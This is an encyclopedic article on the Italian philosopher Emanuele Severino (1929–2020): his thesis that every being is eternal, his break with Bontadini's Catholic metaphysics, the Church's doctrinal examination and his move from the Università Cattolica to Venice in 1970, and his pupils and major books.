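# Emanuele Severino (1929–2020): career and works

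## Education in Brescia and Pavia and the first major book, 1929–1958

Emanuele Severino (26 February 1929 – 17 January 2020) was an Italian philosopher who held that every being is eternal. By "a being" (*ente*, or *essente*) he meant anything that is not nothing: a stone, a person, a thought, and each moment of any of these. He argued that no being comes from nothing or returns to it, and that Western civilization rests on the mistaken belief that beings do. He published more than ninety books, taught at four universities, left one of them after a dispute with the Catholic Church, and wrote for decades in the *Corriere della Sera*. Some considered him the greatest living Italian philosopher, as Tomatis (2020) noted in *Il ricordo del filosofo. Severino, il nuovo Parmenide che scommetteva sull'eterno*, an obituary in the Catholic daily *Avvenire*. Severino began as a gifted defender of Catholic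 metaphysics, and he reached the thesis that set him against it by applying one of its own principles more strictly than his teachers did.

Severino grew up in Brescia, Lombardy, and attended the Jesuit Collegio Cesare Arici there. His brother Giuseppe, eight years older, drew him away from the piano and towards philosophy. Giuseppe studied at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, where Giovanni Gentile was among his teachers, then volunteered for the Alpine troops, went to the French front in 1942 and died there. According to Tomatis, the family discussed Gentile's philosophy at home, so Severino knew it before he encountered it at university. He still completed his studies in composition, and at nineteen he published *La coscienza* (1948), a book of "thoughts for an anti-philosophy" in which the anti-philosophy was music.

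Severino took his degree at the University of Pavia. According to Brino (2024) in *Emanuele Severino*, he lived in the Collegio Borromeo, a residential college. Gustavo Bontadini supervised his thesis, *Heidegger e la metafisica*. Oliani, Cortesi and Vigiani, in *Conversazione con Emanuele Severino*, date the degree to 1950 and the *libera docenza*, then a qualification to teach at Italian universities, to 1951. Bresciaoggi (2025) gives the same years. Testoni and Goggi (2019), in *Heidegger nel pensiero di Severino*, date the thesis defence to 1948, but they also quote Severino's recollection that he wrote the thesis between 1948 and 1949, which fits 1950 better. He taught first at Pavia. Bontadini had meanwhile moved to the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan and worked to bring Severino there, and in 1954 Monsignor Francesco Olgiati invited Severino to lecture at the university.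 His first course there was on Fichte's *Wissenschaftslehre*.

### Bontadini's argument from becoming

Bontadini (1903–1990) called his position neoclassical. He wanted to restate the metaphysics of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, with its proof of an unchanging God, in a form that a reader of modern philosophy could not dismiss as naive. This aim suited the Church of the time, since Pius XII insisted in the 1950 encyclical *Humani generis* that human reason can prove the existence of God. Bontadini's approach was less orthodox because it drew on the philosophy of Gentile, the leading Italian idealist and a prominent figure of the Fascist regime.

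Gentile held that the only true reality is the act of thinking, not the finished thoughts it produces. Nothing exists outside this act, which continually creates itself, so there can be no God beyond the world. Modern philosophers up to Kant had assumed that being lies somewhere behind our representations and that the mind must find a way to reach it. Kant concluded that it cannot. Gentile argued that the assumption defeats itself, because anything we suppose to lie beyond thought is already something we are thinking. Bontadini agreed, and held that being is present in experience from the start, which removes the basis for Kant's ban on metaphysics. He called everything present in this way the "unity of experience", but he rejected as rhetoric Gentile's further claim that this unity is the Absolute, or God. He considered it an open question whether experience is all there is, and thought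 that metaphysics exists to answer it.

Bontadini's answer starts from becoming, or change understood as a thing's coming out of nothing and returning to nothing. A candle flame, for example, does not exist before someone lights the candle, exists while it burns, and then no longer exists. Experience therefore presents being mixed with non-being. But being cannot be non-being, a rule Bontadini called the principle of Parmenides, after the Greek thinker of the fifth century BC who first stated it. If becoming were the whole of reality, as Gentile held, there would be nothing outside the process to bring the flame into being, and its passage from nothing to being would be caused by nothingness. But only what exists can cause anything. Making becoming absolute therefore means treating nothingness as though it were something, which is a contradiction, and reality cannot be contradictory. So becoming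 is not the whole of reality, and there must be an unlimited, unchanging being beyond experience, God the creator, who causes things to pass from nothing to being.

On this account, the flame was still nothing before God made it exist, so appealing to a creator may only move the contradiction elsewhere. Bontadini replied that the mixture of being and non-being is contradictory when taken by itself, but not once we see it as the effect of an unchanging Being's action. Severino accepted the whole scheme as a student but rejected Bontadini's reply in the 1960s.

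### Heidegger as an ally

The thesis applied the scheme to Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who accused the Western tradition of having forgotten the question of being. Severino tried to show that Heidegger, whom most readers considered an enemy of metaphysics, had prepared the way for it, much as Gentile had in Bontadini's history.

Severino argued that the "forgetting" Heidegger attributed to metaphysics could not be an error. Heidegger held that his own inquiry leaves questions about particular beings, including God, undecided, and calling metaphysics a mistake would decide them in advance. Severino therefore took "forgetting" as a neutral name for a direction of research. On his reading, Aristotle and Aquinas looked for the conditions of experience in the things that appear, while Heidegger looked for them in the one to whom things appear, so the two inquiries do not compete.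 Severino also found in Heidegger some first steps of classical metaphysics, including an inference that beings do not depend on their being manifest to us. He concluded that "metaphysics finds in Heidegger an ally and not an enemy".

Heidegger's writings of the 1940s lend this some support. In the *Letter on Humanism* he wrote that his account of human existence decides nothing about whether God exists, and elsewhere he denied that he was thinking against metaphysics. But these statements are neutral, and they neither endorse metaphysics nor begin to prove that God exists. Severino came to think that Heidegger wavered between saying that he could not yet answer the questions of metaphysics and saying that thought can give only historical answers.

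Severino and his teacher Bontadini had already disagreed over the same distinction. A philosopher may regard the unsolved state of a problem as a situation that a solution could end, or as the permanent condition of thought. Bontadini believed that Gentile, without his rhetoric, belonged with those who await a solution. In the preface to the 1994 reissue of his thesis, quoted by Testoni and Goggi, Severino says he had already seen in Gentile the deepest version of the opposite view, so one had to go beyond Gentile to reach metaphysics. Severino was recalling this after more than forty years, though it agrees with his later writing on Gentile.

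Severino never thought to send Heidegger a copy. For a long time the only sign that Heidegger knew of him was an anecdote about a meeting in Bern. The theologian Cornelio Fabro told Heidegger about one of Severino's essays, and Heidegger answered that Severino's "being" was his own *Dasein* (Heidegger's term for human existence) turned into a thing. Friedrich-Wilhelm von Herrmann, Heidegger's last assistant, and the philosopher Francesco Alfieri later studied Heidegger's unpublished manuscripts, which contain three notes on Severino, two from 1958 and one from 1967. The notes concern the thesis and the 1964 essay "Ritornare a Parmenide", and Alfieri presented them at a congress in Brescia in June 2019. They show that Heidegger read Severino, but they are thin evidence that Severino influenced him.

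### *La struttura originaria*

La Scuola published Severino's first major book, *La struttura originaria*, in Brescia in 1958. The book is about the foundation of knowledge, meaning whatever a person must already accept in order to affirm or deny anything. Severino calls this foundation the originary structure. It is a structure because no single axiom is sufficient. It consists of two kinds of basic truths, each immediate in the sense that it needs no proof from anything else.

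Truths of experience make up what Severino calls phenomenological immediacy. When something appears, such as a table, a memory or a pain, its appearing is all one needs to know that it appears. Truths of logic make up logical immediacy, whose core is the principle of non-contradiction, which holds that being is not non-being and that each thing is itself and not another. Marassi (2019), in *The Phenomenological Immediacy and its Structure*, stresses that the two belong together from the beginning. A thing appears as something identical with itself, and the relations between meanings also appear. On this view, untruth is the separation of the two immediacies.

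In many of the book's arguments, Severino traces an apparent difficulty in the foundation to a mistaken separation of things that were never separate. For example, if being is known because it appears, the claim that it appears seems to rest on a further appearing, and so on without end. Severino answers that the things that appear already include their own appearing, so no further appearing is needed. Similarly, the sentence "this surface is red" seems to contradict itself by identifying two different things, a surface and a colour. Severino agrees that it would if the subject were a surface considered apart from its redness, to which the speaker then added redness. In his view, however, the subject is from the outset this-surface-which-is-red, so the sentence states an identity.

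Severino argues that nobody can deny the structure, extending an argument that Aristotle used for the principle of non-contradiction. Aristotle held that one cannot prove the principle from anything more basic but can refute someone who rejects it. Whoever says "the principle is false" means that and not "the principle is true". The denial must be definite and distinct from its opposite, which is possible only through the principle it rejects. It must also appear, or there would be no denial to discuss. The denial therefore relies on what it denies and cancels itself. Goggi and Testoni (2018), in *All'alba dell'eternità*, the proceedings of a Brescia congress for the book's sixtieth anniversary, add the consequence that truth, as the negation of error, requires error to negate and becomes more concrete as the errors do. The argument is strongest against someone who rejects the principle wholesale.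 Its force is less clear against a logician who keeps most statements free of contradiction but admits a few exceptions. The congress organizers gave a central place to a debate on the principle between Severino and the logician Graham Priest.

### The puzzle of nothing

According to the principle of non-contradiction, being is not nothingness. Stating this requires speaking of nothingness, which seems to make the principle rest on a contradiction. In *Osservazioni sul capitolo IV de La struttura originaria*, Simionato distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the first, we posit nothingness as that which absolutely is not, yet as something posited and present to the mind, it is. In the second, we call nothingness the opposite of being, yet if it is absolutely nothing, it is not even an opposite.

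Severino's solution, in the fourth chapter, starts from the claim that every meaning has two parts: the fact that it means something, which is positive, and the content it means. These agree in "house" or "star" but clash in "nothing", where a positive act of meaning has absolute absence as its content. Severino accepts that the meaning "nothing", taken as a whole, is therefore self-contradictory. Its content taken by itself is consistent, however, because nothing is meant as nothing and not as being. The principle of non-contradiction requires only this consistency. It rules out an identity between nothing and being, but it allows a contradictory meaning to exist, just as it allows people to contradict themselves, so the contradiction exists even though what it asserts does not.

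The logician Rudolf Carnap had argued in 1932 that the puzzle is an accident of grammar. "Nothing is outside" looks like a statement about an object called nothing, but it means only that there is no x such that x is outside, or ¬∃x Out(x). Severino replied that his own problem remains after the same translation. In the sentence "there is no x such that x is outside the totality of what is", the words "outside the totality of what is" still have a meaning, and that meaning is precisely nothing.

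In *Nothing Really Matters to Me*, Costantini (2021) argues that both the reply and the solution fail. He agrees with Severino, against Carnap, that "nothing" is sometimes a genuine noun. His main example, taken from Priest, is "God created the universe out of nothing". This does not mean that there is no thing out of which God created the universe, since that would also be true if God had created no universe. Other logicians dispute the example. If "nothing" names an object n, the one different from everything, then n must differ from itself, so n ≠ n; but everything is identical with itself, so n = n. The meaning as a whole is then contradictory, as Severino says, but so is its content, which he needs to be consistent. If "nothing" instead expresses the concept of not being identical with oneself, the content is consistent, and no object falls under it. But the meaning as a whole is then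 consistent too, because a concept can exist without falling under itself, just as the concept of Pegasus exists and has no wings. Neither reading gives Severino both a contradictory meaning and a consistent content, and Costantini concludes that Severino switches between treating "nothing" as a noun and as a concept.

The objection is serious, at least against the wording of the chapter, where Severino does treat the phrase "outside the totality of what is" as if it named something. His defenders can answer that he was describing what any meaning involves, prior to the grammar of nouns and predicates, but they must then explain how a meaning can conflict with its own content when a concept does not conflict with the things that fall under it. Simionato has since proposed a third version of the puzzle, in a book for which Severino wrote the preface. Severino returned to the subject in *Intorno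 al senso del nulla* (2013) without withdrawing his 1958 solution.

### Eternity, and what remained of Bontadini

From the principle so understood, Severino drew the conclusion that made him famous, that everything is eternal. The principle is usually taken to say that a thing is when it is, which allows for a time when it is not. Severino argued that at such a time the thing, which is something, would be nothing, and that the principle rules this out. Goggi and Testoni see the high point of the book in the claim that what a thing is cannot be separated from the fact that it is. An opponent can again use Carnap's method and reply that "the flame has gone out" means that there is no longer any such flame, which does not require a flame that is nothing. Whether one finds the eternity of beings compelling depends largely on whether one thinks this paraphrase leaves anything out.

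The book ends with a difficulty that Severino leaves unresolved. Each thing is itself by differing from everything else, so affirming any one thing implicitly affirms the whole. *Structural Principles in Emanuele Severino's Thought* traces this idea to Hegel and Gentile. Yet the whole never appears to us in all its content. We have it only in outline, and we mistake this outline for the whole. Severino named this "contradiction C", and decades later, talking to Oliani and colleagues, he described it as the finite appearing of the totality. We remove an ordinary contradiction by denying its impossible content, but contradiction C has a true content that appears incompletely, and only the appearing of more of it would help. In the closing lines, Severino describes the manifestation of the unchanging as a task and asks whether it is infinite.

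In 1958 Severino believed he was still working within the metaphysics of his teacher, Bontadini. Both relied on experience and the principle of non-contradiction, and both sought an undeniable knowledge of unchanging being. Severino had explained how they differed in a 1956 essay, "La metafisica classica e Aristotele", written when the book was nearly finished. Bontadini inferred the unchanging from the contradiction in becoming. Severino held that the principle of non-contradiction already contains it, because if being becomes, then before it came it was not, which is absurd. He presented this as a more rigorous version of their common metaphysics. But it leaves little need for a proof of a creator, since things that were never nothing do not have to be brought out of nothing. Scholars disagree about when Severino turned away from classical metaphysics. Giulio Goggi finds the turn complete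 in the 1958 book, while Leonardo Messinese places the book within classical metaphysics and dates the turn to 1964. Spanio adds that Severino took from Gentile the refusal of anything beyond what is present, but rejected the belief in becoming that Gentile shared with Plato and Aristotle.

Most scholars now quote the second edition, which Adelphi published in Milan in 1981. Severino had substantially reworked the text and added a long introduction, dated 1979, in which he calls the book the ground where all his writings receive their proper sense. He also restates the older arguments there in a later vocabulary. The regress about appearing now stops at three levels, the appearing of the appearing of the appearing, because he holds that the three are identical. Readers who want to know how far his thinking had developed by 1958 therefore need the original text, which La Scuola has reissued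 in facsimile. English readers had little more than part of the chapter on nothingness until November 2025, when Bloomsbury published Damiano Sacco's translation, *The Originary Structure*.

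## The break with Catholic metaphysics and the Church's judgment, 1962–1970

Severino came second of three in a competition for moral philosophy at the University of Genoa, and on 20 December 1962 the Università Cattolica appointed him to a chair of philosophy in its Faculty of Education. From February 1963 he also taught moral philosophy in Milan. His standing as a Catholic teacher looked secure. The Vatican office for universities had cleared him to teach in January 1957. In a June 1961 report, quoted in *Structural Principles in Emanuele Severino's Thought*, the faculty credited him with contributing to "the development of the doctrine that inspires the Faculty itself".

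In *Studi di filosofia della prassi*, which Brino dates to 1963 and Severino himself to 1962, Severino asked what philosophy can establish about Christian faith. He held that philosophical truth is certain but incomplete, because only part of the whole ever appears to us, and that faith offers a way to complete it. Since philosophy can neither prove nor refute what faith offers, he called Christianity a "problem", meaning a claim that is neither undeniable nor mistaken and may turn out to be true. He still thought philosophy could establish that a creator God exists.

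The book also contains a method he soon needed for cases where two statements, p and q, both belong to the truth but seem to contradict each other. We cannot drop either one, so some third assumption x, which we have wrongly taken for a truth, must be making them look incompatible. The philosopher has to find x, and if he fails, he must go on holding both.

### "Ritornare a Parmenide"

Severino published the essay "Ritornare a Parmenide" ("Returning to Parmenides") in the *Rivista di filosofia neo-scolastica* in 1964. A sixty-page Postscript, longer than the essay, followed in 1965, and he later collected both in *Essenza del nichilismo* (1972). Parmenides held that being is and cannot not be. On the usual reading, he concluded that the many changing things have no true being. Severino kept the principle but rejected this conclusion. Plato had shown that a tree can differ from a mountain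 without being nothing, so in Severino's view, what Parmenides said of being as such also holds for each tree and each mountain.

The Postscript has an example of a sheet of paper burning to ash. Applied to it, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. The sheet is not nothing, and neither is its whiteness, its shape or the flame that burns it.
2. After the fire we say that the sheet no longer exists. We are then thinking of a time at which the sheet is nothing.
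3. But the sheet is something, so we are thinking of a time at which something is nothing. Aristotle's proviso that a thing is "when it is" merely gives this contradiction a date.
4. Something cannot be nothing at any time, because anyone who denies the opposition between the two has to rely on it.
5. The sheet therefore never was nothing and never will be. The same reasoning applies to every being, so everything is eternal.
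6. We do see the sheet go. But what we see is a white sheet, an approaching flame, a smaller sheet, a thinner flame and finally ash, each appearing when the one before no longer appears.
7. Nobody also sees that the sheet, having stopped appearing, has become nothing. Experience is therefore compatible with step 5, and becoming, accurately described, is the appearing and disappearing of eternal beings.

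In later books Severino preferred the example of wood and ash, and he changed his argument to one that needs no premise about nothingness. If wood becomes ash, he argued, then wood is ash, and so a thing is what it is not. *Identity and difference* uses this later version to compare him with Heidegger.

Anyone persuaded by the Carnap-style paraphrase of such sentences will stop at step 2. For step 4, Severino added a second stage to the refutation he had used in *La struttura originaria*, since the first stage refutes only someone who rejects the opposition in every case. Someone who denies it in a single case, by claiming that red is yellow, must first distinguish red from yellow, since otherwise he is only saying that a colour is itself. His claim therefore depends on the opposition it denies. This answers a logician who wants just a few exceptions better than the 1958 version did, but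 it does not fully refute him, because he can grant that red and yellow are distinct and add that they are also the same.

The 1964 essay stopped short of steps 6 and 7. In it, Severino still accepted that things in time pass into and out of existence, and he placed above them the unchanging whole of being, which already contains everything positive in them. He called this whole God. He argued that God's existence needs no proof, because to affirm that being is and cannot not be is already to speak of God. Even a tree, seen as something that cannot fail to be, takes on a "divine face". He cited "I am who I am", from Exodus, as the highest speculative expression in scripture. Catholic readers could still find a God beyond the world in the essay, but hardly one who had created the world from nothing.

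### Bontadini's objection

Bontadini answered his former student with the old Greek motto "save the appearances". He argued that things visibly come and go, that this is as undeniable as any truth of logic, and that a doctrine that makes becoming impossible therefore denies what is in front of us. He agreed with Severino that it is contradictory for being not to be. When Severino reproached him for never having shown astonishment at the idea, he replied that he might have felt it without expressing it. But he still tried to resolve the contradiction by appealing to an unchanging Being whose power brings the annihilation about. Sanguineti (2003), in *El ser eterno en Emanuele Severino*, notes that this implies treating all change as continual creation and annihilation, although Bontadini never put it in those terms.

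In the Postscript Severino rejected Bontadini's remedy outright. He argued that it is absurd for something to become nothing, whatever the cause. Bontadini had ruled out the thing itself and nothingness as causes and attributed the event to God instead, which for Severino would make Bontadini's God "the creator of the absurd".

Severino applied the method of the *Studi* to the appeal to experience. Here p is the claim that being is unchanging, q is the claim that becoming appears, and x, the intruder, is the definition of becoming as a passage between being and nothing. Severino asked why people say that burnt paper has become nothing, but do not say this of the sun when it goes behind a cloud. His answer was that the sun comes back, while nobody has ever seen a body come back from its ashes. He then asked what would follow if bodies began to return tomorrow, as the sun does. He concluded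 that the belief in annihilation rests on a practical rule about what returns and what does not. The rule has served human life well, but it is an interpretation of what we see. The conservation laws of physics do not remove the belief, because a physicist who holds that matter or energy is conserved still thinks that the things made of it perish.

Bontadini also argued that we understand the word "being" by contrast with the non-being we see in change. Severino answered that its meaning would then depend on the mere fact that things change. If the world stopped changing and all memory of change faded, "being" would mean nothing, and the positivists who dismissed metaphysics as meaningless would be right.

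Severino has the stronger argument on the narrow point about experience. We see ash and infer that the paper is gone for good. But nobody sees the paper continue to exist either, and Severino accepted that experience does not settle what happens to things that vanish. His case for their eternity therefore rests entirely on the first five steps. Bontadini's objection is harder to answer when applied to the paper's appearing. That appearing was there and now is not, and for an appearing, ceasing to appear and ceasing to exist seem to be the same event. By Severino's own rule the appearing is also a being, so it must have left view without ceasing to exist, and a critic can fairly ask what an appearing is when it does not appear.

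Philosophers in the English-speaking tradition have since discussed the thesis in their own debates about time. Graziani and Orilia (2023), in *Severino as a Temporarist Static Eternalist*, classify it as a form of eternalism, the view that past, present and future things all exist. On their reading, the burnt sheet exists but is located at an earlier time, much as Rome exists without being here. They also think Severino is best read as denying that time passes. In the same journal issue, however, Simionato used one of Severino's later books to build a theory in which the present moves across eternal things like a spotlight.

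### The examination

The faculty seems to have found nothing alarming in the two essays. In January 1966, when Severino's three-year probation in the chair ended, it attested to his "rare and deep competence". The first doubts on record came from theologians. In June 1967 Monsignor Carlo Colombo asked Cornelio Fabro, a priest and philosopher, for a confidential opinion. Colombo taught theology in Milan, was a personal adviser to Pope Paul VI, and presided over the Istituto Toniolo, the body that had founded the Cattolica. Fabro traced Severino's error to the version of Parmenides' principle that Bontadini, a teacher still employed by the university, had proposed under Gentile's influence. Colombo did not pursue this point with Severino.

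Someone then reported Severino's writings to the Congregation for Catholic Education, which supervises Catholic universities. The theologian Angelo Bertuletti, who reconstructed the affair in 2005, could not identify this person from the available documents. On 21 March 1968 the Congregation wrote to Colombo that it was worried by the writings' "marked" immanentism (the doctrine that there is nothing beyond the world or beyond thought) and their conflict with Catholic teaching. It objected in particular to the thesis that creation from nothing is absurd, and asked Colombo to obtain a frank clarification.

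Colombo forwarded the documents to Severino on 2 July. He wrote that the Church's infallibility guarantees that a dogma such as creation from nothing is as true as the original revelation, even when the Church states it in the language of metaphysics. Severino replied on 23 July that the truth of being could conflict with some interpretation of revelation, and did conflict with the one Western thought had built, but that reason, once purified, might still agree with revelation. He explained that he was not calling the dogmas false. They might well be true, but he objected to the concepts of being and nothing in which the Church had framed them. He added that he hoped the conversation had only begun.

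In September Colombo rejected the proposal. Following *Humani generis*, he held that revelation carries with it a natural understanding of being. Every school of philosophy presupposes this understanding, he argued, so philosophers are not free to replace it. Severino regarded it as common sense, which he thought philosophy should question. The two men agreed that words such as "being" and "nothing" must mean the same in theology as in philosophy. This made compromise harder, because neither could treat creation from nothing as a figure of speech.

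The case then passed to the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's authority on orthodoxy, partly because Severino himself asked it to examine his writings. Three philosophers gave opinions:

- Fabro found immanentism, pantheism and atheism. He took Severino to mean that God is the eternal process of appearing and that man is the place where this process occurs, and he compared him to Spinoza, Hegel, Gentile and Heidegger.
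- Johannes Lotz raised similar charges more tentatively.
- Enrico Nicoletti wrote in the author's favour. He argued that Severino could call man "the appearing of the Whole" without reducing the whole to what appears in man.

Nicoletti was not a follower of Severino, who had criticized him in the Postscript as one of the Thomists who accepted Parmenides' truth as evident in itself but not to us.

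Severino went to the Congregation for a discussion in January 1970, and it sent him its concluding observations on 12 February. He answered that a mistaken sense of being dominated the language of the dogmas, but that anyone who knew how to look could glimpse the truth of the Christian message even there. In an official letter to Colombo dated 3 April, the Congregation judged Severino's thought incompatible with "some truths of the Catholic faith". Colombo told Severino of the outcome on 6 April, sent him the text on 18 April, and on 28 May forwarded a list of the objectionable propositions, arranged under seven points.

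That academic year Severino gave his last course at the Cattolica, an "Introduction to the problem of salvation". According to Messinese's *Severino e la Parola di Dio verso la «verità salva»* (2021), the course still treated the "Word of God" as a possible way to complete the truth, provided that people stopped interpreting it through the belief that things can be produced and destroyed.

### Dismissal or departure

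Severino left for the University of Venice in 1970. Brino writes that the Cattolica dismissed him. The theologian Grillo (2020) recalls a canonical trial after which Severino had to move. In another version, Severino sought the Church's judgment and left because he agreed with it. The letters support part of each account. An unnamed informant and a Vatican office began the affair, not Severino, but he did ask for the doctrinal examination and later publicly accepted its conclusion. The verdict concerned his doctrine and did not itself order him to leave, but under the law he had little prospect of staying.

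Under Article 38 of the 1929 Concordat, the treaty between Italy and the Holy See, the Cattolica could appoint a professor only after the Holy See had declared that it had no moral or religious objection. Severino received this clearance in 1957. The courts had to decide whether the Church could also withdraw clearance after it did so to Franco Cordero, the university's professor of criminal procedure. Cordero argued that the article covered only appointments. He also argued that, if it went further, it subjected Italian teachers to a foreign authority and violated their freedom to teach, their freedom of religion and their equality before the law. In *Sentenza 195/1972* (1972), Italy's constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, rejected the challenge. It accepted that the rule applied to withdrawals, and reasoned that the freedom to found a religious university would be empty if the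 university had to keep teachers who no longer shared its purpose. It added that professors join by free consent and are equally free to leave.

The judgment came more than two years after Severino's departure, so in 1970 nobody could be sure that the rule would survive. In July 1970, two months after Severino received the list of propositions, the university's governors agreed on a statement that Colombo had the Italian bishops' conference circulate that December as *Documento su alcuni problemi dell'Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore* (1970). Without naming anyone, the governors declared that teachers must have serious religious conviction, and that working at the university without sharing its aims would be "ungenerous and selfish" and could easily become disloyal. In the Cordero case, the university's lawyers argued that a professor who had changed his mind could return to the state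 system, and this is what Severino had done.

### "Risposta alla Chiesa" and later dealings with Catholics

Severino replied at length in a 1971 essay, "Risposta alla Chiesa" ("Reply to the Church"). He agreed that his writings were incompatible with Catholic doctrine but disputed most of the reasons given. He wrote that he had never identified God with the process of appearing, and that the charges of pantheism and atheism therefore failed. In his view, his examiners had interpreted his work through the familiar categories of Western thought and condemned that interpretation. He did reject the God of Aristotle and Aquinas, because that God is an unchanging being contrasted with things that come from nothing. He argued that those who wanted to save Christianity should first refute the claim that to think that a being is not is to think that it is nothing.

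He also turned the accusation back on the Church, arguing that by presenting its doctrine as undeniable truth it was treating Christianity as a product of natural reason, much as the Enlightenment had. In his view, this exposed the doctrine to every objection to the Greek idea of being on which it relied. He thought Christianity could become a genuine "problem" again, and perhaps the Word of God, only if it gave up both the Greek idea of being and its character as faith, by which he meant a conviction cut off from the truth.

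Most of what scholars know about the examination comes from *Il mio scontro con la Chiesa* (2001), in which Severino published the letters and the consultants' opinions. He included only part of Fabro's opinion, which Fabro had already published in expanded form in 1981. Messinese, who teaches metaphysics at the Pontifical Lateran University, thinks the documents contradict Severino's later account of them. Until 1970 Severino was trying to show that his philosophy and Christian faith might be compatible, and the 1971 essay still left room for this. In Messinese's view, Severino afterwards simplified the dispute by widening the incompatibility and tracing it ever further back in his own work. Messinese has a stake in continued dialogue between Severino's philosophy and Christianity, but the texts support his reading. In the *Studi*, Severino had written that faith may be the true way to God.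 In the preface to the 1984 edition, he wrote that the arrival of eternal beings in appearing leads to the salvation of truth, and he no longer gave Christian faith a part in it.

Severino went on writing about Christianity for the rest of his life. In a 2005 book he wrote that religious tradition teaches that the great temptation is to become God, whereas the real one is to believe that we are dust and must therefore seek power, or an alliance with a powerful God, against death. Some theologians took him seriously. Pierangelo Sequeri wrote in 1996 that theology could not revise classical ontology as if Severino had never written. In the week after Severino's death, Grillo called the idea of a Church that prescribes an ontology to philosophers "a tragic illusion". The Cattolica had already welcomed a discussion of his work in March 2018, when the conference on *La struttura originaria* met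 in its Brescia building. There Michele Lenoci, a professor at the university who had attended Severino's lectures between 1966 and 1968, recalled the "solemn calm" with which Severino used to speak.

Severino's best-known Catholic partner in these years was Cardinal Angelo Scola. In 2014 they published a cordial dialogue on dying, *Il morire tra ragione e fede*. Both men denied that death is the end of a person. Christians believe that God raises the dead. Severino held that the dead had never become nothing and so needed no rescue. He thought that people live isolated from the truth, and that this isolation ends after death.

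## Venice and the main philosophical works, from 1970

Severino joined Ca' Foscari, the state university in Venice, in 1970 and was among the founders of its new faculty of letters and philosophy. According to Quotidiano di Ragusa's *Morto Emanuele Severino la notizia dopo i funerali* (2020), he held the chair of theoretical philosophy from that year and directed the Institute of Philosophy, later a department, until 1989. He also taught logic, sociology and the history of modern and contemporary philosophy. He taught there until 2001, according to Dialoghi di Pistoia's *Severino*, and became professor emeritus in 2005. His last course, on identity, was published from recordings in two volumes, *L'identità della follia* (2007) and *L'identità del destino* (2009).

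### The pupils

Many of Severino's Milan pupils followed him to Venice. Tomatis names Salvatore Natoli, Umberto Regina, Mario Ruggenini, Luigi Ruggiu, Luigi Vero Tarca, Italo Valent and Carmelo Vigna, and adds that Massimo Donà and Andrea Tagliapietra joined the group there. Severino offered Luigi Lentini a research grant at the new institute on the day Lentini graduated in Milan. When Lentini objected that he was not a Severinian, Severino asked whether he thought that mattered. Another pupil, Arnaldo Petterlini, recalled that Severino ended a first lecture by saying that he demanded objections rather than tolerated them. Both men told these stories for a conference at Ca' Foscari in May 2012, the source of Davide Spanio's *Il destino dell'essere* (2014).

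Severino's lectures were difficult. In *Homage to the teachers*, Candiotto (2023) recalls leaving her first one happy to have met a philosopher in person but unsure what he had been talking about. Luigi Perissinotto, who headed the department in 2012, stressed that for Severino doing philosophy meant proving and refuting, so that some of his pupils found analytic philosophy a natural partner. In *Sul fondamento da un punto di vista esistenziale e antropologico*, a memoir and essay, former student Cabella names Francesco Berto, later a well-known logician, among the assistants who ran the seminars around 2000.

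Several of Severino's pupils came to reject his central thesis or the way he defended it. Natoli gave his reasons at the 2012 conference. He agreed that the meaning "being" excludes nothingness, and he was willing to call meanings eternal. But he argued that a meaning applies to events only while they occur. When no flame burns, the meaning of "flame" is unchanged but applies to nothing. He thought Severino had mistaken the fixity of a word's meaning for a property of things, which made things seem unable to change. This is close to the Carnap-style paraphrase, though Natoli reached it as one of Severino's pupils. He believed that he had refuted his teacher but added that this was by no means certain.

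The others moved away from Severino's doctrine in different ways. Vigna stayed nearer to Bontadini and defended a God beyond the world. Ruggenini turned to interpretation and the finitude of human truth, which leaves little room for an undeniable truth. Tarca objected to defining truth as the negation of error, since truth then remains tied to error, and he looked for a kind of difference that is not a negation. Donà argued in *Aporia del fondamento* (2000) that the foundation contains a difficulty no one can remove. Umberto Galimberti, a Milan pupil who also taught in Venice, never attacked the doctrine. He wrote about psychiatry and the human body, and told Severino that he would leave ontology to him, as the man who had gone furthest in it.

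In *La lezione di Severino*, a November 2026 article in the *Giornale di Brescia*, Messinese asks why such different philosophers can all count as Severino's heirs. Part of his answer is that some try to hand on the doctrine intact and clear away misunderstandings, while others use it as a starting point for different work. Others rework the originary structure, either to bring it into current debates or to draw consequences that Severino had not drawn. Messinese also suggests that the plurality already exists in Severino's writings, where he finds two ways of developing some of the essential themes. The pupils who stayed closest to Severino share at least the conviction that the principle of non-contradiction is about things and not only about statements. For the wider circle, Messinese accepts Tagliapietra's view that a philosophical style unites them, a common idea of what philosophical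 work is for.

Natoli's recollections support the idea that Severino's pupils knew him at different stages of his thought. *La struttura originaria* and "Ritornare a Parmenide" shaped the Milan generation, which worked mostly on whether the eternity of being is undeniable. The Venice pupils arrived when Severino was already speaking of destiny and technique, and concentrated on those themes.

### *Essenza del nichilismo*

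*Essenza del nichilismo*, the book that made Severino known beyond the universities, came out early in his Venice years. The Brescia publisher Paideia issued the first edition in 1972. Some scholars date the book to 1971, and Brino gives both dates in the same article, but Severino had only signed the preface in the summer of 1971.

The book is a collection, although Severino insisted that its pieces develop a single thought. The oldest is his inaugural lecture of 1962–63 on Anaximander. "Ritornare a Parmenide" and its Postscript open the volume. "Il sentiero del Giorno" (1967) and "La terra e l'essenza dell'uomo" (1968) extend their argument from being in general to Western history and human life. Severino had published these two in the *Giornale critico della filosofia italiana*, which Gentile founded, rather than, as before, in the Catholic university's review. The book also contains conference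 papers on the death of God and on infallibility, a reply to critics and the "Risposta alla Chiesa". For the second edition, in 1982, he added a 1980 paper on truth.

Severino reads the history of philosophy as the development of one mistake. To save the many changing things from Parmenides' principle, Plato insisted in the *Sophist* that what is not nevertheless is, in some way. Sacco (2026) points out in *The Truth of War* that Plato also described things in the *Republic* as oscillating between being and not-being. Aristotle gave the mistake its most exact form with his proviso "when it is". Severino tests the companion phrase, "when being is not", by substitution. If the thing has become nothing, we should be able to say "when nothing is not" instead. Nobody accepts the substitute, because the speaker still means the thing that used to be there. The speaker is therefore unknowingly thinking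 of that thing as nothing, which Severino calls nihilism.

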